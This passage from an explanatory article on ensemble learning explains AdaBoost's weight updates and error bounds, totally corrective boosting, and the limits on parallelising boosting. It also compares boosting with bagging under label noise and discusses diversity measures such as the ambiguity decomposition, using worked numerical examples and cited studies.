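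A mistake that B shares with A now adds 1/6 to B's weighted error, while a mistake on any other question adds 1/14. A learner that minimises weighted error will therefore choose the B that shares no mistakes with A, if that hypothesis is available.

Suppose it is, and that the learner then returns the voter C that is wrong on questions 7, 8 and 9:

| Round | Hypothesis | Wrong on | Weighted error | Vote weight |
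|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 2, 3 | 30% | 0.42 |
| 2 | B | 4, 5, 6 | 21.4% | 0.65 |
| 3 | C | 7, 8, 9 | 13.6% | 0.92 |

No two voters are wrong on the same question, and any two of these vote weights add up to more than the third, so the weighted vote is right on all ten questions.

### How fast the training error falls

The weights also limit how many training examples the final vote can get wrong. Each round multiplies an example's weight by e^(aₜ) if hₜ gets it wrong and by e^(−aₜ) if hₜ gets it right, then divides it by Zₜ. If the weighted vote gets the example wrong, the hypotheses that erred on it have at least as much vote weight as the others, so the product of the exponential factors is at least 1. The example's final weight is then at least 1/m divided by Z₁Z₂…Z_T. Since all the weights add up to 1, at most a fraction Z₁Z₂…Z_T of the examples can have a final weight that large.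 Boyd-Graber gives the same intuition in *Boosting*, a set of lecture slides: misclassified examples must end up heavy, and there is not enough weight for many of them.

With γₜ = ½ − εₜ for the edge in round t, Zₜ equals √(1 − 4γₜ²), which gives

training error ≤ Z₁Z₂…Z_T ≤ exp(−2(γ₁² + γ₂² + … + γ_T²)).

The bound can be loose. After the three rounds on ten examples, it is 52%, although the vote makes no mistakes. But it falls exponentially as long as the edges do not shrink towards zero. With an edge of 0.2 in every round, it drops by about 8% per round. The training error on m examples is a multiple of 1/m, so it must be zero once the bound is below 1/m. For 1,000 examples and an edge of 0.2, that takes 80 rounds.

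With an edge of 0.01, AdaBoost needs about 34,500 rounds to guarantee a training error below 0.1%, while nested three-way votes may need over half a million hypotheses to reach the same error rate. However, Schapire's guarantee for nested votes applies to new inputs from the original distribution, whereas the AdaBoost bound applies only to the training examples.

If T independent voters each have an edge of γ, their majority errs with probability at most exp(−2Tγ²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent quantities strays from its average. AdaBoost has the same bound when every edge is γ, although its hypotheses are not independent. Schapire's construction matches the exact error of independent voters.

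### The smallest change that cancels the last hypothesis

Many other sets of weights would also give A an error of one half. For example, half the weight could go on question 1, which A gets wrong, and half on question 4, which it gets right. The other eight questions would then have no effect on the training of the next hypothesis.

Kivinen and Warmuth (1999), in *Boosting as Entropy Projection*, explain what is special about AdaBoost's choice. They measure the change from old weights d̃ to new weights d by the relative entropy,

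Δ(d, d̃) = Σ dᵢ ln(dᵢ/d̃ᵢ),

which is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise. They call a hypothesis uncorrelated with the training data when its right and wrong answers have equal total weight. Among all weights that make the last hypothesis uncorrelated in this sense, AdaBoost's are the ones with the smallest relative entropy to the old weights.

In the ten-question example, AdaBoost's first update has a relative entropy of 0.087, compared with ln 5 = 1.61 for putting all the weight on questions 1 and 4. AdaBoost's change is smaller because it keeps the proportions within each group. Questions 1, 2 and 3, for example, have equal weights both before and after the update.

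Kivinen and Warmuth describe this as a compromise between two conflicting goals. The new weights should remove the last hypothesis's edge, so the learner has to find something new. They should also stay close to the old weights, which preserves the emphasis from earlier rounds and avoids overreacting to noise. The smallest change that removes the edge has size −ln Zₜ, which is also how much round t lowers the logarithm of the error bound. A hypothesis with a larger edge therefore requires a larger change in the weights and lowers the bound by more.

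When hypotheses answer only yes or no, AdaBoost's formula for aₜ gives the smallest change exactly. If their answers come with degrees of confidence, the formula only approximates that change, and finding the exact one takes a numerical search.

### What the new weights leave open

The hypothesis hₜ has no edge under the new weights, so the next hypothesis cannot be the same. If the next one has an edge of γ, its weighted error differs from hₜ's by γ, so the two must disagree on inputs with a total weight of at least γ. If γ is small, the next hypothesis can still closely resemble hₜ.

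The errors may therefore stay correlated. Suppose the weak learner guarantees an edge of only 0.05. After A, it may return the B that is wrong on questions 1, 2 and 4, since its weighted error of 40.5% meets that guarantee. Under equal weights, the correlation between the errors of A and B is 0.52. B then gets a vote weight of 0.19 instead of 0.65, and AdaBoost's bound falls more slowly.

An earlier hypothesis can also become useful again. If B is wrong on questions 4, 5 and 6, the weights after A and B are 10.6% on each of questions 1 to 3, 16.7% on each of 4 to 6, and 4.5% on each of 7 to 10. B's error is now 50%, but A's has fallen from 50% to 31.8%. If the learner finds no hypothesis with a lower error, it may return A again, which adds to A's vote weight without adding a new member. If B is instead wrong on questions 1, 2 and 4, A's error rises to 55.2%.

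Later hypotheses need not be accurate on the original distribution. Under the weights that follow the first A and B, a hypothesis that is wrong on questions 1, 2, 7, 8, 9 and 10 has a weighted error of 39.4%, so AdaBoost would give it a positive vote weight even though it is wrong on six of the ten questions. It is useful because it gets questions 4 to 6 right, which B gets wrong.

### Correcting for all earlier hypotheses

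If cancelling the last hypothesis is useful, cancelling all the earlier ones at the same time may seem better. Kivinen and Warmuth call such an update totally corrective. It looks for the weights closest to the old ones that give every hypothesis so far an error of exactly one half.

When A is wrong on questions 1, 2 and 3 and B is wrong on 1, 2 and 4, this gives questions 1 and 2, which both get wrong, a weight of 19.4% each. Questions 3 and 4, which only one of them gets wrong, have 11.2% each, and the other six have 6.5% each. Under these weights, A and B each have an error of 50%, whereas AdaBoost's update would leave A at 55.2%.

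No simple formula gives these weights in general. Kivinen and Warmuth suggest picking the hypothesis whose error is furthest from one half, applying AdaBoost's update for that hypothesis, and repeating. If suitable weights exist and the procedure starts from equal weights, it takes at most 2 ln(m)/c² updates until, for every hypothesis, the total weight of the examples it gets right differs from the total weight of those it gets wrong by less than c.

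Suitable weights may not exist. If A, B and C are wrong on questions 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, giving each an error of one half would require a total weight of 150%. No weighting does better than one ninth on each of the first nine questions, which leaves all three hypotheses with an error of one third. *Totally Corrective Boosting Algorithms That Maximize the Margin* therefore replaces the equality with an upper limit on the edges of all past hypotheses, and the algorithm adjusts this limit as it runs.

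It is less clear that totally corrective updates lead to better ensembles. For a given sequence of hypotheses, their error bound is at least as good as the bound for updates that correct only for the last hypothesis. But different weights would lead the learner to return different hypotheses, so the comparison is of little use for predicting what would happen in practice. *Totally Corrective Boosting Algorithms That Maximize the Margin* proves the same limits on the number of rounds for both kinds of algorithm, so those limits give no reason to expect the totally corrective kind to need fewer rounds.

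Kivinen and Warmuth use the totally corrective algorithm mainly as a theoretical comparison. They expect that it may sometimes overfit, or fit chance patterns in the training data, and note that AdaBoost can already do so when the data are very noisy. They propose a softer alternative that penalises any remaining correlation with the last hypothesis without forcing it to zero.

*Entropy Regularized LPBoost* (Warmuth, 2008) lists four later algorithms as totally corrective: LPBoost, TotalBoost, SoftBoost and ERLPBoost. According to the paper, LPBoost gives many examples a weight of zero. This would happen in the ten-question example if A and B had no mistakes in common. Cancelling both would put half the weight on questions 1 to 3, half on questions 4 to 6 and none on the other four. ERLPBoost adds a relative entropy term, which spreads the weight more smoothly.

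### The vote weights and the rule for independent voters

AdaBoost's vote weights closely resemble the optimal weights for independent voters. If p = 1 − εₜ, Nitzan and Paroush's weight of log(p/(1 − p)) equals 2aₜ. The factor of two applies to every voter, so it does not change the result of the vote.

The two rules differ in which error rate they use. Nitzan and Paroush's rule for independent voters uses each voter's error rate on the questions the committee will face, while AdaBoost uses the error rate under the weights of the round in which the hypothesis joined. In the three-round example, A, B and C are each wrong on three of the ten questions, so the rule for independent voters would weight them equally. AdaBoost gives C more than twice the vote weight of A because C is right on the questions that A and B got wrong. A hypothesis that is wrong on six of ten questions gets a negative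 weight under the rule for independent voters, which reverses its answers, but AdaBoost can give it a positive weight.

Berend and Kontorovich call the similarity "striking" and do not rule out a deeper connection. They note that their experts are static, whereas AdaBoost's learners have access to labelled examples. The rule for independent voters finds the best vote weights for a finished committee. AdaBoost uses εₜ both to set the vote weight of hₜ and to reweight the examples on which the next hypothesis trains.

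### Labels, and an edge on every distribution

Boosting requires correct labels, because Schapire's second step and AdaBoost's update both depend on which inputs the last hypothesis gets wrong. Schapire's third step is a partial exception, since finding the inputs where h₁ and h₂ disagree doesn't require labels, but training h₃ on those inputs does.

Mistakes also become harder to find as the hypotheses improve. If h₁ errs on 1% of inputs, it takes 100 labelled draws on average to find one of its mistakes. Schapire shortened the wait by making h₁ err more often during training, then restored the original h₁ for the final vote. AdaBoost avoids the wait by reusing a fixed training set, but a hypothesis may make few mistakes on that set. If it errs on ten of 1,000 equally weighted examples, those ten carry half the total weight in the next round, and each counts 99 times as much as an example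 it got right. A wrong label among the ten would therefore have a large influence.

The other requirement is an edge on every distribution the algorithm produces. In the university lecture *Boosting*, Mehta defines a weak learner as one that beats chance no matter how the inputs are distributed. An edge on the original distribution alone is not enough. Schapire cites Kearns and Valiant's result on monotone Boolean functions, which are yes/no functions whose answer never changes from yes to no when one of their inputs changes from no to yes. If all inputs are equally likely, an efficient learner can do slightly better than chance on these functions, but no efficient learner can learn them to arbitrary accuracy.

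For a fixed training set and a finite collection of hypotheses, the learner can meet the requirement exactly when some weighted vote of the hypotheses gets every training example right. If the learner always has an edge, AdaBoost finds such a vote, because its error bound eventually falls below 1/m. Conversely, suppose such a vote exists. On every example, the hypotheses that are right have more vote weight than those that are wrong. This remains true when we average over the examples with any set of weights, so at least one hypothesis is right on more than half the total example weight.

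A weak learner can fail this condition on a very small problem. *Weak Learning, Boosting, and the AdaBoost algorithm*, a 2015 tutorial by Jeremy Kun, uses decision stumps, which are rules that look at a single feature, such as whether an email contains a certain word. Suppose an email is spam exactly when it contains one of two words but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. Every stump is then right on only two of the four combinations, so its edge and vote weight are both zero. The example weights do not change, and AdaBoost makes no progress. A learner that can use both words at once avoids this problem.

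Contradictory labels cause the same problem for any learner. If the training set contains the same email twice, once labelled as spam and once as not spam, AdaBoost could in principle put half the weight on each copy, and then no hypothesis would beat chance.

In practice, people rarely prove that their weak learner meets the condition. Kun remarks that they tend to pick something simple and keep it if the error rate is low. AdaBoost allows this because, as Boyd-Graber notes, it does not require the size of the edge or the number of rounds in advance. It measures εₜ in each round, and its bound depends only on the edges the learner achieves. A learner that would fail on some distributions can still succeed if AdaBoost never produces them, but nobody can predict which ones it will produce, since each depends on the mistakes of earlier hypotheses.

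## When does refocusing beat independent copies?

Refocusing has an advantage when a weighted vote of several hypotheses available to the learner is right on every input but no single one is. Bagging can make nearly the best possible use of the training data when one hypothesis can fit all of it. Bagging also usually beats boosting when many labels are wrong.

Suppose inputs come in ten equally common kinds and the learner has only three hypotheses. D is wrong on kinds 1 and 2, E on kinds 4 to 6, and F on kinds 7 to 9. The learner returns whichever has the lowest weighted error on its training examples. With several thousand examples, it returns D on practically every resample, so bagging produces copies of D and their vote is wrong on 20% of inputs. AdaBoost also starts with D, but after reweighting, the learner returns E and F in the next two rounds. As in the earlier example with ten questions,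 no two members are wrong on the same kind and any two outvote the third, so the vote is right on all ten kinds.

### Where bagging is already optimal

In *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, Larsen (2022) proved that bagging needs as few training examples as any method, up to a constant factor, if every member fits its own resample perfectly. Given m random labelled examples, a PAC ("probably approximately correct") learner must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with an error of at most ε on new inputs. The theorem assumes that the true rule belongs to a known class of hypotheses and that all labels are correct.

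The number of examples required depends on how flexible the class is. Theorists measure this by the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that hypotheses in the class can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "spam if the email has more than k links", d is 1 because, given two emails with different numbers of links, no such rule can label only the one with fewer links as spam.

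With probability at least 1 − δ, bagging on m training examples has error at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/m. The bound requires 18 ln(2m/δ) resamples, which is 233 for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. To reach error ε, a single hypothesis that fits all the training data can need more examples by a factor of about log(1/ε), so the guaranteed saving from voting is modest.

The proof builds on an algorithm that Hanneke published in 2016, and its main idea is a way to limit shared mistakes. Suppose the vote of a group of members is wrong on 4% of inputs, and none of them trained on a certain 1,000 of the examples. The group will be wrong on about 40 of those 1,000, while another member that did train on them is right on all 40. Those 40 are a random sample of the group's mistakes, so if 40 is large compared with d, the new member is probably right on most of the group's other mistakes too.

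Hanneke chose his training sets so that large groups of them would always leave out many of the same examples. Random resamples lack this property. If ten full-sized resamples are drawn, only about 0.005% of the examples will be missing from all ten. Larsen got around this by sorting all possible resamples into overlapping collections that each have Hanneke's structure.

This argument does not apply to a weak learner. With an edge of 0.1, a hypothesis can be wrong on 40% of its own training examples, including all 40 of the group's mistakes. In the example with D, E and F, every member trains on plenty of examples of kinds 1 and 2 and still gets them wrong.

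### The price of working in sequence

Bagging can train all its members at once, while boosting must train each hypothesis before it can compute the weights for the next. A boosting algorithm could try to use fewer rounds by training on many distributions in each one. Such an algorithm is described by its number of rounds, p, and the number of calls it makes to the weak learner in each round, t. Calls within a round cannot depend on one another's results. AdaBoost makes one call per round and needs on the order of ln(m)/γ² rounds for its usual accuracy guarantee.

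Karbasi and Larsen (2023), in *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting*, proved that going far below ln(m)/γ rounds requires exponentially many calls per round. This left open whether a milder reduction might be cheap. Lyu, Wu and Yang (2024), in *The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting*, showed that it is not, because any algorithm with fewer than about 1/γ² rounds needs a number of calls exponential in d. Da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2024), in *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting*, then found almost the exact trade-off. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the best possible algorithm satisfies

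p × ln t = d ln(m)/γ².

For a given learner and training set, the right-hand side is fixed, so halving the number of rounds squares the number of calls per round. An algorithm that uses 1,000 calls per round would need about a million per round to finish in half as many rounds, and about a trillion per round to finish in a quarter as many.

To prove their limit, Karbasi and Larsen construct a weak learner that reveals as little as possible. A simplified version with an edge of 0.05 works as follows:

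1. Give every input a random label, so that the training examples contain no information about the labels of other inputs.
2. Choose a random hidden set that contains 90% of the inputs. In the first round, the weak learner's hypotheses are right outside the hidden set and random inside it. On a distribution spread over many inputs, they are right on about 10% + 90% × ½ = 55%.
3. In every later round, replace the hidden set with a random 90% of itself.

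Sending a thousand spread-out distributions in the same round does not help, because the algorithm does not yet know where the hidden set is and cannot aim any of them at it. After ten rounds the hidden set still contains 35% of all inputs, and the algorithm can only guess the labels of those outside its training set. A distribution concentrated on a few inputs might fall mostly inside the hidden set by chance, so the construction also includes many random hypotheses, one of which will do well on so few inputs by luck. These measures fail so rarely that only an algorithm making an enormous number of calls can expect to find an exception.

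The hidden set shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2γ per round, so this construction cannot work for much more than 1/γ rounds. Lyu and colleagues obtain a stronger limit by revealing less in each round. For each input, their weak learner tosses a coin that shows the correct label with probability ½ + γ, and all spread-out distributions in the same round get the same tosses. Finding which label the coin favors takes on the order of 1/γ² tosses, and each round supplies only one per input. With an edge γ of 0.05, 1/γ² is 400, compared with 20 for 1/γ.

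The algorithms that do save rounds combine bagging with boosting. They draw many resamples according to the current weights and train a hypothesis on each in parallel. They then carry out R boosting steps without further training, each time picking from this pool a hypothesis that has an edge under the latest weights and updating the weights. This reduces the number of rounds by a factor of R, because checking a hypothesis takes only predictions. But every step moves the weights further from the ones that produced the pool, so the pool must grow exponentially with R to still contain a useful hypothesis.

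The saving in rounds requires random resampling. AdaBoost computes an example's weight only from its label and the answers of earlier hypotheses. As Lyu and colleagues recount, Long and Servedio had already proved that algorithms that set weights this way need about 1/γ² rounds, even with unlimited calls to the weak learner in each round.

These limits all concern the worst case, in which the weak learner is as unhelpful as its edge allows. Boosting may be far easier to parallelise with an ordinary learner on ordinary data. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which similar combinations of bagging and boosting worked well.

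### Voting among boosted ensembles

Bagging and boosting can also be combined to save data. *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (2023) shows that, with some weak learners, AdaBoost needs at least a logarithmic factor more training examples than the best possible method. Three hybrid methods avoid this extra factor. Each trains several AdaBoost-style ensembles on different parts of the data and takes a majority vote.

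| Hybrid | Training data for each ensemble | Number of boosted ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Ritzert's | Overlapping subsets, chosen by Hanneke's scheme | About m^0.79, or 1,500 for 10,000 examples |
| Bagged AdaBoost | Random resamples | Proportional to ln(m/δ) |
| Majority-of-5 | Five separate pieces of the training set | 5 |

Larsen and Ritzert, in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, gave the first method that needs only the minimum number of examples, and proved that no method can improve on that number by more than a constant factor. Bagged AdaBoost follows from Larsen's work on bagging. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Mathiasen (2024), in *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning*, introduced Majority-of-5, whose guarantee covers only the average error over random training sets.

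The proof uses the same quantity as Eckhardt and Lee's model of independent programmers. Let θ(x) be the probability that AdaBoost, trained on a fresh random sample, errs on input x. The five ensembles train on separate data, so they err independently on a given input. At least three must err for the vote to be wrong, and there are ten ways to choose three, so the vote errs with probability at most 10θ(x)³. If θ(x) is 1%, that is at most 1 in 100,000.

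Inputs with a large θ could still make the vote wrong, as the hard inputs did in the earlier example where one copy erred on 80% of them. Boosting limits how common such inputs can be. AdaBoost's weighted vote is right by a clear margin on every training example, which keeps its error low on any region that contains many of them. A region with high error must therefore contain few training examples, and so must be rare. The proof shows that inputs with θ near v make up a share of at most a constant times d/(γ²mv²). Multiplying this share by v³ shows that they add at most a constant times v × d/(γ²m) to the error. Summing over v = ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on bounds the total by a constant times d/(γ²m), which is the optimal rate.

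With three ensembles, two mistakes would make the vote wrong. The factor would then be v² instead of v³, so every level of v would contribute equally and the sum would no longer stay within a constant factor of the optimum. Høgsgaard and colleagues suspect that three ensembles are enough anyway and that a sharper analysis of AdaBoost would prove it.

They also ran a pilot experiment on four real data sets and one artificial set designed to be hard for AdaBoost. On the real data, the weak learner was a decision stump, and each boosted ensemble ran for 300 rounds. They varied the number of ensembles from three to 29 and averaged the accuracy over five runs.

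On the three large data sets (130,000 to 495,000 examples), the version with separate pieces seemed to have an advantage, while the other two hybrids did no better than plain AdaBoost and sometimes did worse. On the two small sets, bagged AdaBoost beat plain AdaBoost and the version with separate pieces did poorly. The smaller real set has 768 patients. After 20% are held back for testing, splitting the rest into 29 pieces leaves each ensemble about 21 patients. With results this mixed, the evidence for the hybrids is mainly theoretical so far. Part of any gain over a single ensemble could also come from size, since a vote of 29 ensembles contains 8,700 stumps.

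### Simple members and full decision trees

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Experiments with a New Boosting Algorithm*, compared boosting with bagging on 27 benchmark problems. Since both methods vote among many hypotheses, they used the comparison to separate the effect of changing the distribution from the effect of voting. They tried three base learners:

- a decision stump,
- a rule that requires several tests to hold at once,
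- C4.5, a standard program that builds full decision trees.

With the two simple rules, boosting was significantly and uniformly better than bagging. It was only slightly better with C4.5, and Freund and Schapire called those results "less compelling".

Their explanation separates error into variance, which comes from the accidents of a particular training set, and bias, which would remain after averaging over many training sets. Bagging mainly reduces variance. Boosting may reduce variance too, because it also averages many hypotheses, but it can reduce bias by combining hypotheses that are right on different inputs. In the example with D, E and F, D's 20% error is all bias, since a new training set would produce D again. A full decision tree can represent complicated rules, so it has less bias for boosting to remove.

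The basic version of AdaBoost needs a weighted error below 50%, which is harder for simple rules to achieve when there are more than two possible labels. With ten labels, random guessing is wrong 90% of the time. Freund and Schapire therefore designed a version that weights each pair of an example and a wrong label. If earlier hypotheses confuse a handwritten 7 with a 9, this version can focus the next hypothesis on telling that 7 from a 9.

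Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, used C4.5 on 33 data sets. He compared 200 bagged trees with up to 100 boosted trees, and added a third method that trains 200 trees on the same data but picks each split at random from the 20 best. A selection of his error rates:

| Data set | One tree | Bagged | Random splits | Boosted |
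|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | 12.3% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| King and rook against king (chess) | 18.9% | 14.6% | 13.1% | 10.3% |
| Sonar | 31.7% | 27.9% | 19.7% | 16.4% |
| Vehicle | 29.7% | 26.0% | 25.1% | 22.2% |
| Splice (DNA) | 5.7% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Horse colic | 15.2% | 14.4% | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| Breast cancer (breast-y) | 26.6% | 26.9% | 25.9% | 31.8% |

Boosting was significantly better than bagging on eight of the 33 data sets and significantly worse on one, with no clear difference on the other 24. Boosting was significantly better than a single tree on 17 data sets and bagging on 11, and neither was significantly worse on any. Boosting's apparently worse results on horse colic and breast cancer are within the range of chance, since the error rates there have margins of four to five percentage points. Dietterich warns that his main statistical test finds differences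 too often, so some of the eight differences in boosting's favor over bagging may not be real.

The pattern agrees with Freund and Schapire's results for C4.5. In *Popular Ensemble Methods*, Opitz and Maclin ran a similar comparison on 23 data sets and also used neural networks as ensemble members. They found that bagging almost always beats a single classifier but is sometimes much less accurate than boosting.

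### What wrong labels do

Dietterich then took nine data sets on which at least two of the methods had differed significantly and replaced a share of the labels with wrong ones, chosen at random. The table shows how often one method was significantly better than, significantly worse than, or tied with another.

| Labels made wrong | Boosted against bagged | Boosted against one tree | Bagged against one tree |
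|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 better, 0 worse, 4 tied | 6 better, 0 worse, 3 tied | 4 better, 0 worse, 5 tied |
| 5% | 1 better, 5 worse, 3 tied | 3 better, 3 worse, 3 tied | 6 better, 0 worse, 3 tied |
| 10% | 1 better, 6 worse, 2 tied | 2 better, 3 worse, 4 tied | 5 better, 0 worse, 4 tied |
| 20% | 0 better, 6 worse, 3 tied | 3 better, 6 worse, 0 tied | 7 better, 0 worse, 2 tied |

Mislabelling 5% of the examples was enough to reverse the ranking of boosting and bagging. At 20%, boosting was worse than a single tree on six of the nine data sets.

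AdaBoost's update causes the damage by shifting weight onto the false labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training labels are wrong, and the first hypothesis gives the true answer on all 50 of those examples and on 900 of the other 950. It disagrees with 100 labels, so the update raises the total weight of the 50 false labels from 5% to 25%. Now suppose the learner returns a perfect hypothesis, which gives the true answer on every input. The false labels alone give it a weighted error of 25%, and the next update raises their total weight to 50%. In the following round, the perfect hypothesis does no better than chance on the weighted examples, and any hypothesis that does better must agree with at least some of the false labels. The perfect hypothesis also gets a vote weight of only 0.55, compared with 1.10 for the flawed first one.

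In bagging, false labels make up about 5% of every resample, no matter how many members the ensemble already has. Each false label is missing from about 37% of the resamples. In Dietterich's experiment, bagging's advantage over a single tree grew as the noise increased. This is likely because each tree fits the false labels in its own resample, which makes the trees less alike and leaves more variance for voting to remove.

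Gradient boosting, which Friedman introduced in 2001, refocuses by changing the examples' targets instead of their weights. Each new member learns to predict the residuals, which in the simplest version are the correct values minus the ensemble's current predictions. If a house sold for $300,000 and the ensemble predicts $260,000, the next member's target for that house is $40,000. For yes/no labels, a common version predicts the probability of a yes, and the residual is the label (1 for yes, 0 for no) minus that probability.

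Residuals of this second type limit the influence of a wrong label. In AdaBoost, an example's weight is proportional to e^v, where v is the total vote weight against its label minus the total vote weight for it. At v = 3, the example counts about 20 times as much as one on which the ensemble is evenly split. A yes/no residual has size 0.5 when the ensemble is evenly split and cannot exceed 1, so a wrongly labeled example has at most twice the influence of an evenly split one. Later members can still fit the false labels if training continues long enough.

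Da Cunha and colleagues report that modern gradient boosting programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM often achieve state-of-the-art results but may need hundreds or thousands of rounds.

### Conditions that favour each method

Boosting is the better choice when the members are simple, the labels are reliable and there is time to train in sequence. Bagging suits members that can fit the data on their own but change a lot from one resample to the next, and it is safer when a noticeable share of the labels may be wrong.

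Dietterich points out that bagging gradually loses its effect as the training set becomes very large, unless the trees also get larger, because every resample then has enough examples to produce nearly the same tree. Boosting depends less on unstable members because it can change the training distribution much more than resampling can, for example by putting most of the weight on a few examples. This may help explain the letter-recognition result, where bagging had twice the error of boosting on a large training set. Random splits did almost as well as boosting there, so on large data sets a stronger source of independent randomness can sometimes replace refocusing.

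When these conditions conflict, comparing the methods on held-out data can settle the choice. Høgsgaard and colleagues recommend this for choosing between their method and bagged AdaBoost. It works even if some of the held-out labels are wrong. With two classes and a share r of labels flipped at random, a method with true error e has an expected measured error of r + (1 − 2r)e. If r is below one half, the method with the lower true error also has the lower expected measured error, but the gap is smaller. With 20% of labels flipped, a true difference of five percentage points becomes an expected measured difference of three, so detecting it takes more examples.

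## Is diversity what makes an ensemble accurate?

Held-out data can show that one ensemble beats another, but not why. The usual explanation is that more diverse members share fewer mistakes, so more of their mistakes cancel. When an ensemble averages numerical predictions, its error is lower than a typical member's by exactly the amount the members disagree. In a vote, disagreement lowers the error where the majority is right and raises it where the majority is wrong.

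### The ambiguity decomposition

Suppose several members estimate the price of a house and the ensemble reports their average. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived a simple identity for its squared error. Let y be the true value, fᵢ the prediction of member i and f̄ the average prediction. Each member's error splits into two parts:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

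Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

average of (fᵢ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(f̄ − y) × average of (fᵢ − f̄).

The last term is zero because deviations from an average cancel. Rearranging leaves

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

The ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus their spread. Krogh and Vedelsby call the spread "ambiguity", and the identity is known as the ambiguity decomposition. It holds on every input, and also for a weighted average whose weights add up to 1.

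Since the spread cannot be negative, the squared error of the average is never greater than the mean squared error of its members, although it may be greater than that of the best member. The earlier formula for the variance of an average is a special case. If B members are right on average, each with variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, their expected spread is (1 − ρ)σ²(1 − 1/B). Subtracting this from σ² gives the formula, ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

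It may seem to follow that more spread is always better. But the spread and the members' errors depend on the same predictions, so changing one usually changes the other. Here are four pairs of predictions for a true value of 100:

| Predictions | Average | Average member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 and 106 | 105 | 26 | 1 | 25 |
| 100 and 110 | 105 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
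| 94 and 106 | 100 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 104 and 116 | 110 | 136 | 36 | 100 |

Moving the predictions from 104 and 106 to 100 and 110 multiplies the spread by 25 but doesn't make their average more accurate, because the members' average error rises by as much as the spread does. The last two pairs have the same spread, but one pair's average is exactly right and the other's has the largest error in the table.

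Krogh and Vedelsby note that more spread lowers the ensemble's error if the members' own errors do not rise. They also conjectured that accepting worse members can help if the spread rises by more than the members' average error. To test this, they withheld different training examples from each of five neural networks. With 40 of 200 examples withheld from each network, the ensemble's error was the same as with none withheld. In other set-ups it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Sollich and Krogh did find a case where worse members help. In *Learning with ensembles*, they solved a simple model with linear members exactly and found that large ensembles do better when each member overfits its training data.

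### Why votes have no such identity

In the ambiguity decomposition, the gain from averaging does not depend on the true value. The predictions 104 and 106 have a spread of 1, so the squared error of their average is 1 lower than their average squared error, whether the right answer is 100 or 500. With voting, the same disagreement can help or hurt, depending on the right answer. Suppose three voters answer yes, yes and no. If the right answer is yes, a third of the voters are wrong and the majority is right, so voting improves on the average voter by one third. If the right answer is no, two thirds of the voters are wrong and so is the majority, so voting does worse than the average voter by one third.

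Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that when each answer counts only as right or wrong, the difference between the members' average error and the ensemble's error depends on the correct label. Replacing the majority vote with any other combining rule does not remove this dependence.

### Measures of diversity

Researchers have nevertheless proposed dozens of numerical measures of diversity for classifiers. Three common ones compare which inputs the members get right.

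- The Q statistic of a pair is (ad − bc)/(ad + bc), where a is the number of inputs that both get right, d the number that both get wrong, and b and c the numbers that only one or only the other gets right. Its expected value is 0 for independent members, and negative values mean that the mistakes tend to fall on different inputs.
- Disagreement is the share of inputs on which exactly one member of a pair is right.
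- Kappa corrects disagreement for chance. For an ensemble with average accuracy p and average disagreement D, it equals 1 − D/(2p(1 − p)). It is 1 if the members never disagree and, when they are equally accurate, 0 if they disagree as often as independent members would.

For the three voters on ten questions, the measures take these values:

| Arrangement | Average Q | Average disagreement | Kappa | Vote wrong |
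|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 0% | 1 | 30% |
| Independent (the draw shown earlier) | −0.26 | 47% | −0.11 | 20% |
| Disjoint | −1 | 60% | −0.43 | 0% |
| Overlapping pairs | 0.36 | 33% | 0.21 | 40% |

Like the pairwise correlation earlier, all three measures rate the overlapping pairs as more diverse than identical voters, although their vote is worse.

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compares ten measures in four experiments to find out how much this matters. It uses rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the ensembles by diversity gives the same order as ranking them by benefit, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table omits the sign because some measures fall as diversity rises.

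| Ensembles | Rank correlation of diversity with the benefit of combining |
|---|---|
| Simulated votes of 3, 5 or 9 members, with all pairs about equally dependent | At least 0.94 for every measure |
| All 563 arrangements of three members that are each right on 18 of 30 objects | 0.51 for Q, 0.52 for disagreement and kappa, 0.74 for the best measure |
| 14,700 teams of three classifiers on breast cancer data, each using different features | 0.17 for Q, 0.20 for kappa, 0.33 for disagreement, 0.38 for the best measure |
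| Nine members made by bagging or at random, on two data sets | 0.08 to 0.30 on average |

The diversity measures worked almost perfectly in the first experiment, where Kuncheva and Whitaker gave the members nearly equal accuracy and made every pair about equally dependent. When they allowed some pairs to be more dependent than others, the link between diversity and accuracy weakened. In one of the 563 arrangements, the members' mistakes were slightly negatively correlated, but the vote was right on only 57% of objects, compared with 60% for each member. On real data, they judged the correlations between diversity and accuracy too low to be useful for prediction.

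The main exception was the double-fault measure, the share of inputs that both members of a pair get wrong. In one bagging experiment, its correlation with the accuracy of the vote reached −0.95. But this measure partly reflects how accurate the members are, because it counts their mistakes. Shipp and Kuncheva found that only double fault and one other measure, difficulty, tracked the accuracy of the majority vote reasonably well. This did not surprise them, since both measures partly reflect the members' accuracy.

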